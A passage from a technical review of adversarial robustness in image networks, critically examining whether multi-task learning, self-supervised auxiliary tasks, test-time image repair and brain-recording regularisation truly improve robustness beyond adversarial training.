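| Segmentation alone | 48.6 | 5.0 |
| With image reconstruction | 49.6 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial training, segmentation alone | 42.0 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial training, with depth | 43.3 | 19.5 |

The auxiliary task added 1.2 points by itself and 2.4 on top of adversarial training, while adversarial training alone added 12. Without adversarial training, both networks lost almost all ability to segment the image. Depth estimation followed a similar pattern, as adding segmentation reduced the average depth error under 100 steps of PGD only from 10.8 to 9.7, compared with 1.8 on clean images.

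The comparison under adversarial training wasn't quite equal. According to the supplement to *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, the program attacked each batch twice, first for the main task alone and then for the main and auxiliary tasks together, and updated the multi-task network after each attack. The single-task network got only the first attack and update. Over the same number of passes through the data, the multi-task network therefore got at least twice as many adversarial updates, which could account for some of the 2.4 points.

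The larger experiment used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of the 110 combinations of a main task and one auxiliary task drawn from a set of 11. They attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255 and reported that the auxiliary task helped in 90 of the 110 cases, with a mean relative improvement of 10.23%. The printed results contain 88 improvements and two cases that worsened by less than 0.2%.

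A few large gains raise the mean, and the median gain is about 7.6%. Adding segmentation cut the depth error under attack by 59%, but image reconstruction became slightly worse on average when it was the main task.

Mao and colleagues also chose the weight of the auxiliary loss in a way that favoured the multi-task models. For each pair they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the higher robust accuracy, whereas each main task had a single baseline. If the auxiliary task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two runs would still beat a single baseline two times in three, or in about 73 of 110 cases. The count of 88 is well above 73, but the ten pairs for each main task share a baseline, so one baseline that scored low by chance could produce ten apparent gains.

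All the attacks in these experiments used gradients, so the results don't rule out that some auxiliary tasks made the gradients less useful to the attacker but left the network just as fragile.

### The larger test of 2022

Ghamizi and colleagues used the same 11 tasks and tested combinations of a main task with one or more auxiliary tasks. Their standard attack was 25 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget in the earlier single-task experiments.

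Dense tasks have no natural equivalent of robust accuracy, so they measured relative task vulnerability, the average relative increase in a task's error:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{error under attack} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}\right].$$

A value of 5 means that the attack makes the error six times as large. The measure allows comparisons between tasks with different units, but it also depends on clean performance. If two networks both have an error of 0.12 under attack, and their clean errors are 0.02 and 0.04, their vulnerabilities are 5 and 2. The second network looks more robust only because its clean error is higher.

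The benefit of extra tasks depended on the conditions of the test:

- **Norm.** Extra tasks helped against L2 attacks, as Mao and colleagues had claimed, but not reliably against L∞ attacks.
- **Budget.** The benefit was unreliable at budgets above 4/255.
- **Architecture.** Extra tasks gave no reliable benefit on any of the architectures. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task models.

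These results limit the original claim more than they contradict it, because Mao and colleagues ran their single-task experiments at 4/255 and mostly on smaller networks. The difference between norms is also hard to interpret. Ghamizi and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for both norms. If they applied that figure directly to the L2 length, the L2 attack was extremely weak, since an L∞ attack at 8/255 on a 256 by 256 pixel image can produce a change more than 400 times as long. The theorem is most accurate for tiny changes, so the size of the attack may explain the result better than the norm does.

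### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They define the marginal vulnerability of a new task as the change in the network's joint vulnerability when the attacker adds that task to the set under attack. With equal task weights, they prove that to a first approximation

$$\text{marginal vulnerability} \;\le\; \varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| + \max_{i\le N}\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|\Big).$$

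The limit depends on the new task's gradient and the largest gradient among the existing tasks, not on the number of tasks, *N*.

This is only an upper limit, so it is compatible with the 1/√*M* result. For two independent tasks with gradients of length 1, the earlier theorem predicts that joint vulnerability falls from ε to 0.71ε, while the new one says only that it rises by no more than 2ε. The triangle inequality gives a tighter limit:

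$$\text{marginal vulnerability} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{N+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| - \mathbb{E}\|G_N\|\Big),$$

where $G_N$ is the averaged gradient of the first *N* tasks. A new task can therefore raise joint vulnerability only if its gradient is longer, on average, than the current joint gradient. This supports the view that the choice of task matters, although the possible increase does shrink as *N* grows.

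To test the idea, Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks and then attacked more and more of those tasks together. Joint vulnerability often rose, mostly when they added segmentation to the attack. But the networks had learned all five tasks from the start, so the experiment did not measure the effect of learning another task.

Segmentation contributed most to vulnerability when the attacker targeted all the tasks at once, yet it was one of the most helpful auxiliary tasks when the attacker targeted only depth or surface normals. Its large contribution may partly reflect the scale of its loss, since it uses cross-entropy and the other tasks use absolute errors.

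### Reweighting the tasks

Reweighting the tasks in the training loss seemed to work much better than adding tasks with equal weights. Ghamizi and colleagues applied weights that Taskonomy's creators had chosen to stop one task from dominating training to all 20 ordered pairs of five tasks. Reweighting made the main task less vulnerable to PGD in every pair.

They then repeated the test with Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and with their weighted gradient attack (WGD). The table shows relative task vulnerability for three main tasks, each alone and with segmentation as the auxiliary task. Occlusion edges are the outlines where one object hides another.

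| Main task | Auxiliary task and weights | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | None | 5.61 | 23.88 | 13.57 |
| Depth | Segmentation, equal | 5.74 | 17.17 | 12.86 |
| Depth | Segmentation, adjusted | 1.25 | 18.27 | 12.66 |
| Surface normals | None | 10.82 | 19.02 | 18.12 |
| Surface normals | Segmentation, equal | 7.43 | 12.99 | 13.05 |
| Surface normals | Segmentation, adjusted | 6.61 | 12.35 | 17.00 |
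| Occlusion edges | None | 22.57 | 81.77 | 90.19 |
| Occlusion edges | Segmentation, equal | 12.93 | 135.4 | 45.35 |
| Occlusion edges | Segmentation, adjusted | 6.44 | 125.8 | 106.9 |

For depth with segmentation, reweighting cut vulnerability under PGD by 78%, from 5.74 to 1.25, but under Auto-PGD vulnerability rose slightly, from 17.17 to 18.27. Reweighting lowered vulnerability under PGD in all 20 pairs. Under Auto-PGD, it lowered vulnerability in only 11 pairs and raised it in 8, which is about what one would expect if reweighting had no effect.

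Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that reweighting masked the gradients. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller weight on a loss can't by itself slow the attack. The reweighting probably changed the loss surface of the trained network. They did not run a gradient-free attack, which could have helped identify the cause. Whatever the cause, the PGD figures are misleading, because Auto-PGD did far more damage to the same networks.

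The problem also occurred with equal weights. For occlusion edges, all four auxiliary tasks appeared to lower vulnerability under PGD, by 15% to 43%. Under Auto-PGD, all four made the network 66% to 110% more vulnerable than the single-task model.

### Which gains survive?

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that adding less vulnerable tasks is the only way to make a multi-task model more robust. They also say that every single-task model in the test has at least one more robust multi-task counterpart, but occlusion edges has none under Auto-PGD with equal weights. Their summary is too negative about some other tasks. With equal weights, 11 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable than the single-task model under PGD, and seven of those 11 were also less vulnerable under Auto-PGD. Two other pairs, including depth with segmentation, were less vulnerable under Auto-PGD but not under PGD.

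Surface normals showed the most consistent gains. All four auxiliary tasks reduced vulnerability under Auto-PGD with either set of weights, and segmentation reduced it by about a third. But under WGD, the reweighted pair of surface normals and segmentation had a vulnerability of 17.00, close to the single-task figure of 18.12, so most of the advantage it had under Auto-PGD disappeared. With equal weights, the pair's advantage held under both attacks.

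Depth was also less vulnerable under Auto-PGD when the auxiliary task was segmentation or Euclidean depth, a slightly different measure of distance. Euclidean depth helped most, reducing vulnerability from 23.88 to 13.50 with equal weights. The two depth tasks are nearly the same, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrelated tasks give the most protection. When the roles were reversed, ordinary depth reduced the vulnerability of Euclidean depth by 25% with equal weights but increased it by 36% with adjusted weights.

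The single-task results show roughly how noisy these figures are. A network with one task has nothing to reweight, so its results should be the same in the equal-weight and adjusted-weight halves of the original table. Under Auto-PGD, they are 23.88 and 23.19 for depth, 20.15 and 18.29 for Euclidean depth, and 81.77 and 68.06 for occlusion edges. Results can therefore differ by up to about 20% even when the tasks are the same.

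Under WGD, the corresponding results agree to within half a percent for all of these tasks. The same trained networks probably appear in both halves, which would mean that the larger differences come from randomness in Auto-PGD. If so, the table doesn't show how much vulnerability varies between training runs of the same model. That variation can be large. In the TRADES experiments described earlier, changing the random seed halved accuracy under AutoAttack. The 28% advantage of depth with segmentation is larger than the attack noise for depth, but several training runs per model would be needed to show that the auxiliary task caused it.

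The segmentation results are not very informative in this test. Segmentation error can't exceed 1, and under Auto-PGD its relative vulnerability was between 0.88 and 0.93 for every model, so the attack may have done nearly the maximum possible damage each time.

Ghamizi and colleagues also looked for ways to choose auxiliary tasks that take little compute. Clean performance correlated with robustness at 0.98, and vulnerability on a ResNet-18 correlated with vulnerability on a ResNet-50 at 0.94. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 25 models, from five main tasks with five options each. Vulnerability differs enormously between main tasks, so pooling them can produce a high correlation even if the method is poor at choosing the best auxiliary task for any one of them.

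### Balancing an attack across tasks

A joint attack on the plain sum of the losses tends to concentrate on whichever task has the largest gradient. WGD tries to correct this by giving each task a weight that changes as the attack proceeds:

$$w_i(t) = \frac{L_i(t)/L_i(0)}{\text{average over tasks of } L_j(t)/L_j(0)}.$$

Here $L_i(t)$ is the loss of task *i* after *t* steps. The attacker multiplies each task's gradient by its weight before adding them. The formula comes from GradNorm, a method for balancing tasks during training, where it gives more weight to tasks whose losses have fallen little. In an attack the losses rise, so the same formula increases the imbalance by giving more weight to the tasks already damaged most. For example, if two losses both start at 1 and reach 3 and 1, the weights become 1.5 and 0.5.

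With a single task, the weight is always 1, so WGD has nothing to balance. Even so, the vulnerability of the depth-only network was 5.61 under PGD and 13.57 under WGD. Some other difference between the attacks must explain that increase, and it may also explain much of WGD's advantage on multi-task models.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, make the same criticism of WGD's weights and propose dividing each gradient by the current loss. They first called their attack GB-MTA and later renamed it the Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA). Each step moves in the direction

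$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}\Big),$$

which aims for the largest average relative increase in the losses. Suppose that at one pixel the segmentation loss is 2 with a gradient of 4, and the depth loss is 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5. The plain sum is 3.5, so an ordinary joint attack raises the pixel value. The balanced sum is 4/2 − 0.5/0.1 = −3, so DGBA lowers it. As a task's loss rises, its weight falls, and the attack gives more weight to the others.

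In the final version, published in December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 networks with different amounts of sharing on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for segmentation, depth and surface normals. For the network that shared its whole backbone between the three tasks, Auto-PGD on the summed losses worsened performance by an average of 67%, and the DGBA version by 109%. An evaluator who used only the sum would have badly underestimated the joint vulnerability that the 1/√*M* theorem describes. Attacking depth alone did more damage than either, worsening average performance by 134%, probably because depth errors can grow without limit.

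They also compared shared networks with separate ones and concluded that sharing parameters makes a model more vulnerable. On NYUv2, the average damage from DGBA with Auto-PGD rose from 88% for three separate networks to 109% for the fully shared one, but some networks with much less sharing suffered more than 120%. On a small version of Taskonomy with five tasks, damage instead fell from 270% with separate networks to 193% with full sharing. The separate networks had three to five times as many parameters in total, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing.

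The evidence that sharing spreads damage from one task to another is more consistent. Zhang and colleagues attacked only segmentation. With separate networks, the average damage to the other two tasks was 2% of the damage to segmentation, and with full sharing it was 46%. This matters for Mao and colleagues' safety argument that a car could rely on one task if an attacker disrupted another. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) develops a related idea, comparing the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation model to detect an attack. It still describes the positive effects of multi-task learning on robustness as "quite well-explored", although the results of 2022 and 2025 make those effects far less certain.

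Adversarial training again had a much larger and more consistent effect than the choice of tasks. On the fully shared NYUv2 network, it reduced the damage caused by DGBA with PGD from 89% to between 17% and 29%, depending on the attack used in training. It also lowered average clean performance by 14% to 17%.

### From dense prediction to classification

None of the 11 Taskonomy tasks is image classification, and the 1/√*M* theorem has little relevance to a classifier with an auxiliary task, because an attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to disturb the depth map as well. In the earlier example with four tasks, the joint attack was half as effective against each task as an attack on that task alone. The correct test therefore uses the classification loss alone. If an evaluator attacked the whole training loss, including the auxiliary term, robust accuracy could appear to rise just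 because the attack was partly directed at an irrelevant output.

The sizes of the gains don't carry over to classification either. A 10% reduction in depth error under attack may come from small improvements at thousands of pixels, while a classifier's answer for an image is right or wrong. If an auxiliary task slightly reduces the damage from an attack but the correct class still doesn't have the highest logit, robust accuracy doesn't change. But a small improvement could correct the answers for many images if they were close to the decision boundary.

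The possible mechanism applies to classifiers, since an auxiliary task can change the layers that the classifier uses. The results for surface normals suggest that this sometimes helps, and those for occlusion edges suggest that it can do harm while appearing to help under PGD. The effect on classifiers has to be tested separately, and studies such as *GAT* (2023) do this by combining auxiliary tasks with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

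## Do self-supervised tasks add real robustness to adversarial training?

Labels for depth or segmentation take effort to collect. In a self-supervised task, a program generates the labels from the images, so a designer can add the task to any image collection without manual labelling. Most of the evidence on classifiers with such tasks comes from networks that also had adversarial training, so the question is whether adding the task makes a network more robust than adversarial training alone does.

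### Rotated and scrambled images

In a rotation task, the program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. In a jigsaw task, the program cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces, and the network predicts the arrangement. Sixteen pieces have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, so designers pick a limited set in advance and label each one.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, argue that predicting rotation forces a network to learn shapes. A zebra's stripes may be enough to identify it, but they don't reveal whether the picture is upside down. The team attached a rotation output layer to the last shared layer of a classifier and trained both with the loss

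$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\mathrm{CE}\big(h(R_r(x')),r\big).$$

Here *x′* is the attacked training image, *f* is the classifier, *R_r* rotates the image by angle *r*, and *h* predicts the angle. They set λ to 0.5. Setting λ to zero gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

### A gain of 5.6 points under PGD

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD and tested it with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The test attacks targeted only the classification loss.

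| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | PGD, 100 steps of 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, with rotation | 83.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Adding the rotation task to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain in robust accuracy grew with the perturbation budget. Both attacks could cross the whole allowed range, and the longer one found no more errors, so the attacks had probably converged. But both used cross-entropy, and an attack with a different loss might find more errors.

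To check for gradient masking, the team ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at randomly shifted copies of the image, and they report that it did not reduce accuracy any further. This makes missing or zero gradients an unlikely explanation for the gain, but gradient-free attacks are usually too weak to confirm a gain of a few points. The paper predates AutoAttack, and there seems to be no published AutoAttack result for this network.

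Another result from the same paper suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. With TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, the best model with rotation gained only 1.22 points over TRADES alone. That model beat standard adversarial training by 7.79 points, so TRADES alone must have scored about 51.4%, a point more than standard adversarial training with rotation. Changing the main loss therefore improved robustness slightly more than adding the second task did. Early stopping might also produce gains this size.

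Self-supervision adds very little robustness without adversarial training. *GAT* reports that ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks had 3.2% robust accuracy with a rotation task and 0.6% with a jigsaw task. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found the same vulnerability in SimCLR and EMP-SSL, two methods that learn mainly by self-supervision. SimCLR learns to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image. To make it robust, the paper adds a PGD-attacked version as one of the copies, which is a form of adversarial training.

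### Where the second loss enters

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, varied how the extra task enters adversarial training. They made a second, transformed copy of each batch for the self-supervised task and either left it unattacked or attacked it using the classification loss alone or both losses. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

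| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.5% | 67.0% | 44.7% | 34.6% |
| Rotation, copy unattacked | 86.6% | 68.7% | 44.5% | 33.9% |
| Rotation, attack on classification loss | 86.2% | 69.0% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| Rotation, attack on both losses | 84.6% | 68.6% | 48.1% | 38.8% |
| Jigsaw, attack on both losses | 83.9% | 67.9% | 47.6% | 37.7% |

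When the copies were not attacked, the rotation task helped on clean images and at small attack budgets but hurt slightly at 8/255 and above. Attacking both losses gave the largest gain, 3.4 points at 8/255. Kucer and colleagues compare this to training against an ensemble of attacks, because the network must withstand changes aimed at two different goals.

The last three versions generate twice as many attacked images per update as the baseline. This can't fully explain the 3.4-point gain, because the version that attacked only the classification loss had the same advantage and gained just 1.1 points. Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because the paper reports the baseline twice, at 44.7% and 44.0%, so results for the same method can differ by at least 0.7 points.

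These results conflict with an earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that attacking the rotation loss during training made little difference. The two set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted all four rotations of every attacked image, while Kucer and colleagues used one random rotation per image.

Jigsaw worked almost as well as rotation, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on predicting angles in particular. When Kucer and colleagues rotated the training images without adding the second loss, adversarial training did worse, so the benefit also doesn't come from the rotated images alone.

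They also tried pre-training the network on the self-supervised task, using attacked images. The better of two versions raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 45.9% when followed by plain adversarial training. When the main training already included the rotation task, both versions scored slightly below the 48.1% reached from random starting weights. These results replicate part of the 2019 gain but share its main weakness, because all the figures come from PGD with the classification loss.

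### Guided adversarial training

Several researchers from the 935-model study of multi-task robustness helped develop guided adversarial training (GAT). GAT trains a classifier on one or more auxiliary tasks alongside its main task, penalizes disagreement between the tasks' gradients, and weights the losses automatically. The attack used in training targets only the main task.

For two tasks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at an angle φ, the penalty, which *GAT* calls a curvature measure, is

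$$\xi = (1-\cos^2\varphi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}.$$

If the gradients have equal lengths, this simplifies to (1 − cos φ)². The value is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and close to 4 when they point in nearly opposite directions. Despite its name, the measure compares two gradients at one point and doesn't measure how a gradient changes from one image to the next.

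The theory behind the penalty is weak. The paper's theorem, a weighted version of the 1/√*M* result for two tasks, implies that a joint attack becomes stronger as the gradients align, yet the penalty encourages alignment. The case for the penalty is mostly empirical. Among adversarially trained models, the correlation between ξ and robust accuracy was −0.86.

The weighting rule is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). At each update, it chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Suppose two losses have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A small step along the combined gradient then lowers both losses by the same amount. If the shortest sum is zero, no small step can lower every loss at once, and training has reached a Pareto-stationary point. GAT applies the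 rule to the clean and attacked losses of each task and to the gradient penalty.

The headline result is 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. That network learned rotation together with a task called Macro, in which it decides whether the image shows an animal or a vehicle. Macro isn't self-supervised, because its labels come directly from the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The 56.21% is also a result under ten-step PGD, and *GAT* gives no AutoAttack figure for this network. It does give both figures for networks with a single auxiliary task:

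| Auxiliary task | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28, PGD | WideResNet-28, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 39.1% | 27.0% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Jigsaw | 44.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 32.8% | 16.0% |
| Rotation | 56.5% | 36.1% | 13.8% | 41.1% | 25.7% |
| Macro | 73.7% | 48.4% | 32.5% | 46.6% | 34.4% |

Neither self-supervised task helped under PGD, and both greatly reduced clean accuracy. Rotation did much worse under AutoAttack, where it halved the ResNet-50's robust accuracy. Macro improved the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.3 points under PGD and 5.5 under AutoAttack. On the larger WideResNet-28, it raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points under PGD but lowered it by 1.9 under AutoAttack.

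The ResNet-50 baseline is also weak. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, far higher than any network in this table. An auxiliary task that improves a weak baseline may be fixing a training flaw that a better set-up would not have.

Jigsaw's apparent gain of 2.6 points on the ResNet-50 is also doubtful because the same network scored 23.0% under Auto-PGD alone, and its AutoAttack score should be no higher. The two tests may have used different images or settings. The paper also lists the same four AutoAttack scores for the WideResNet-28 and for a much larger network, which is probably a copying error.

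*GAT* lists 36.5% robust accuracy for the rotation method of Hendrycks and colleagues, less than for plain adversarial training. This isn't good evidence against rotation, because the entry's clean and robust figures exactly match those of a network in one of *GAT*'s ablations that learned the Macro task, with training attacks on both tasks.

The ablations suggest that the weighting rule matters more than the presence of a second task. With equal weights, Macro reached only 32.2% under PGD, compared with 48.4% with MGDA. Impartial multi-task learning, another automatic weighting rule, reached 48.2%. Removing the gradient penalty lowered robust accuracy to 44.3% but raised clean accuracy from 73.7% to 83.5%. More tasks did not always help, and adding jigsaw to Macro and rotation halved robust accuracy from 56.2% to 28.2%. However, all these comparisons used PGD, and in the earlier multi-task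 study most of the benefit of reweighting disappeared under Auto-PGD.

Transfer tests also suggest gradient masking. Attacks made on an ordinary single-task network succeeded on 85% of images when tried on a network with a rotation task. Neither network had adversarial training. *GAT* concludes that multi-task learning by itself leaves the same vulnerable regions in place and makes them harder for gradient attacks to find.

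### Chest X-rays

The other headline result concerns CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. *GAT* measures performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, robust AUC rose from 50% to 83% when the network also learned to predict the patient's gender. The gender labels come from patient records, so this task is not self-supervised either.

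The 83% comes from the best of 18 combinations of three diseases and six auxiliary tasks. Robust AUC improved in 12 combinations and fell in six. Learning to predict gender lowered it from 56% to 31% for edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. Among the self-supervised tasks, rotation helped with atelectasis and pneumonia but not edema, while jigsaw helped with all three.

The attack looks unreliable. In seven of the 21 rows, including one without an auxiliary task, AUC was higher under attack than on clean images. For atelectasis with rotation, it was 78.3% under attack and 74.5% without. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so a working attack should not improve the diagnosis. The atelectasis baseline had also barely learned its task, with a clean AUC of 59%. The auxiliary tasks helped that network diagnose the disease, but these results don't show how much robustness the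 tasks added.

### Repairing an attacked image

A self-supervised loss has another use, because a program can compute it without knowing an image's correct category. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, use it to repair images before classification, in a defence called SOAP. They assume that an attack which disturbs the shared layers enough to change the category will also make the network worse at the auxiliary task. The defence therefore runs PGD in reverse, changing the image to lower the auxiliary loss:

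$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{aux}}(x^t)\big)\Big)$$

Here γ is the step size, and Π keeps the repair within its own budget. The defender doesn't know how large the attack was, so the program tries several repair budgets and uses the smallest one that minimises the auxiliary loss.

SOAP trains the network on classification and an auxiliary task, without adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues tried three auxiliary tasks: reconstructing the image, predicting its rotation, and giving consistent answers for two altered copies of it. They also reported that the defence withstood an attack on both the classification and auxiliary losses.

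In 2021 Mao, Chiquier and others proposed a similar repair for networks that already had adversarial training. They used a contrastive loss, which is low when a network represents altered copies of the same image similarly and other images differently. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, added rotation and inpainting (filling in a missing part of the image). On CIFAR-10, their repair raised accuracy under PGD from 63.9% to 65.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 87.7%. The contrastive task alone gave 65.3% under PGD. The 0.3-point difference is smaller than the reported standard error of 0.4, so there is little evidence that the added tasks improved robustness.

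In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed attacks for nine defences that run an optimisation or similar procedure on each image, including SOAP and the contrastive repair. They used Auto-PGD with BPDA to get gradients through the repair steps, and averaged over the randomness of the contrastive version.

| Defence | Reported | Adaptive attack | Same network, no repair | Time per image |
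|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times longer |
| Contrastive repair | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times longer |

SOAP's robustness almost disappeared. An attacker who accounts for the repair can search for images that the network still misclassifies after the repair, and such images existed for nearly the whole test set. The contrastive repair left the network slightly less robust than with no repair, although the evaluation did not reproduce the contrastive defence exactly, because it processed images in batches of 50 instead of the original 512. All nine defences were weaker than their papers had reported, and four made an already robust network less robust.

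These results also undermine the 1.7-point gain that Lawhon and colleagues reported. In their tests, an attacker who knew about the repair did no better than standard PGD, which suggests that their adaptive attack was too weak.

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) continues the work on repair with a component that designers can combine with reconstruction, consistency or contrastive tasks, and reports results under AutoAttack and for the worst case. But Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack was not built for defences that optimise at test time, so even a good AutoAttack score would leave open whether the method adds real robustness until someone attacks the whole repair procedure.

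### Why adversarial training limits masking

SOAP lost 47 points of robust accuracy when Croce and colleagues attacked it properly, while the contrastive repair lost about five. Most of this difference comes from the networks to which the repairs were applied. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness, so nearly all of its measured robust accuracy can be an artifact of a poor attack. An adversarially trained network remains robust on many images, which limits how much a poor attack can overstate its robust accuracy.

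Adversarial training also tends to keep gradients usable. The attacked training images stay difficult, so the network is less likely to become so confident that its gradients round to zero. Training on a multi-step attack also requires the network to classify images correctly at many points around the original, which makes catastrophic overfitting less likely. The unstable TRADES runs showed that neither effect is guaranteed.

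An error of a few points is enough to account for most gains from auxiliary tasks. An example is the gain reported in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022), where the auxiliary task is to classify a second collection of labelled photographs. Lee and Lee train the network adversarially on both collections. If a photograph looks too unlike the main dataset, they instead train the network to give every main category the same probability. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. PGD and an attack using the margin loss each ran for 100 steps.

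| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.9% | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| With Places365 | 57.0% | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| With ImageNet | 57.6% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 55.2% | 53.9% |
| TRADES with ImageNet | 59.8% | 58.0% | 56.6% |

Adding Places365, a dataset of scene images, raised accuracy by 6.1 points under PGD but by only about one point under AutoAttack. Attacking with the margin loss alone revealed most of this drop. The gain from adding ImageNet to TRADES shrank much less, from 3.2 points under PGD to 2.7 under AutoAttack. Extra data can therefore add some robustness to an adversarially trained network, but the gain under PGD is a poor measure of how much.

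The 5.6-point gain from the rotation task in 2019 was measured with the same kind of PGD attack. If it shrank in the same proportion as the Places365 gain, about 0.9 points would remain, and if it shrank like the TRADES gain with ImageNet, about 4.8 would. These figures are only illustrations, since a different task could give a different result. Hendrycks and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could retrain the two networks with several random seeds and run AutoAttack on them.

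## Does training on brain recordings make classifiers more robust?

The small changes that fool a network barely affect human vision. Some researchers have therefore used brain recordings for the auxiliary task. They show photographs to a person or an animal, record the neural responses, and train a network to classify images while also reproducing some property of those responses. They hope the layers shared by the two tasks will process images more as a brain does, making the network harder to attack.

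### Predicting responses or matching similarities

In the simpler design, a second output layer predicts the response of each neuron or electrode. If $r_k(x)$ is the recorded response of neuron *k* to image *x* and $\hat r_k(x)$ is the prediction, the auxiliary loss for *K* neurons is usually

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(x)-r_k(x)\big)^2 .$$

The other design compares pairs of images. The researchers subtract the average response from each image's pattern of responses and compute the cosine similarity of the two patterns, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. They do the same for a layer of the network and penalise the difference. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used the loss

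$$L_{\text{sim}} = \big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{network}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}})\big]^2 ,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of images *i* and *j*. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch between 0.8 and 0.9 costs about 14 times as much as one between 0 and 0.1.

Li and colleagues argue that matching similarities is a tighter constraint than prediction. Suppose a layer has two features, with values (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for another after subtracting the averages, so the similarity between the images is 0. Replacing the second feature with the sum of both changes the values to (1, 1) and (0, 1) and raises the similarity to 0.71. A linear output layer can undo this change by subtracting the first feature from the second, so the prediction loss stays the same while the similarity loss rises.

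Both losses use only clean images, and a network can match the brain on these and still be fragile. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted linear output layers to 14 pre-trained networks to predict human brain-scan responses. The networks predicted these almost equally well, but image changes too small for people to see could shift their predictions drastically. Adversarially trained networks were much more stable at similar prediction accuracy. The networks' own weights stayed fixed, so the study didn't test training on brain data.

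### Recordings from mice and monkeys

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in mouse primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing, while the mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. Single responses are very noisy, so the team first trained a small network to predict them and computed the similarities from its predictions. They then trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with the similarity loss added. For comparison, they trained other networks to match shuffled mouse similarities or similarities from VGG-19, an ordinary image network.

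For each of 1,000 test images, the team searched for the smallest change that caused an error. They used PGD for the L∞ norm and a gradient-based attack that follows the decision boundary for L2, and tried many settings for both. The table shows the median size of this change, so a higher figure means more robustness.

| Similarities used in training | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64/255 | 0.09 |
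| VGG-19 | 0.71/255 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.77/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.87/255 | 0.13 |

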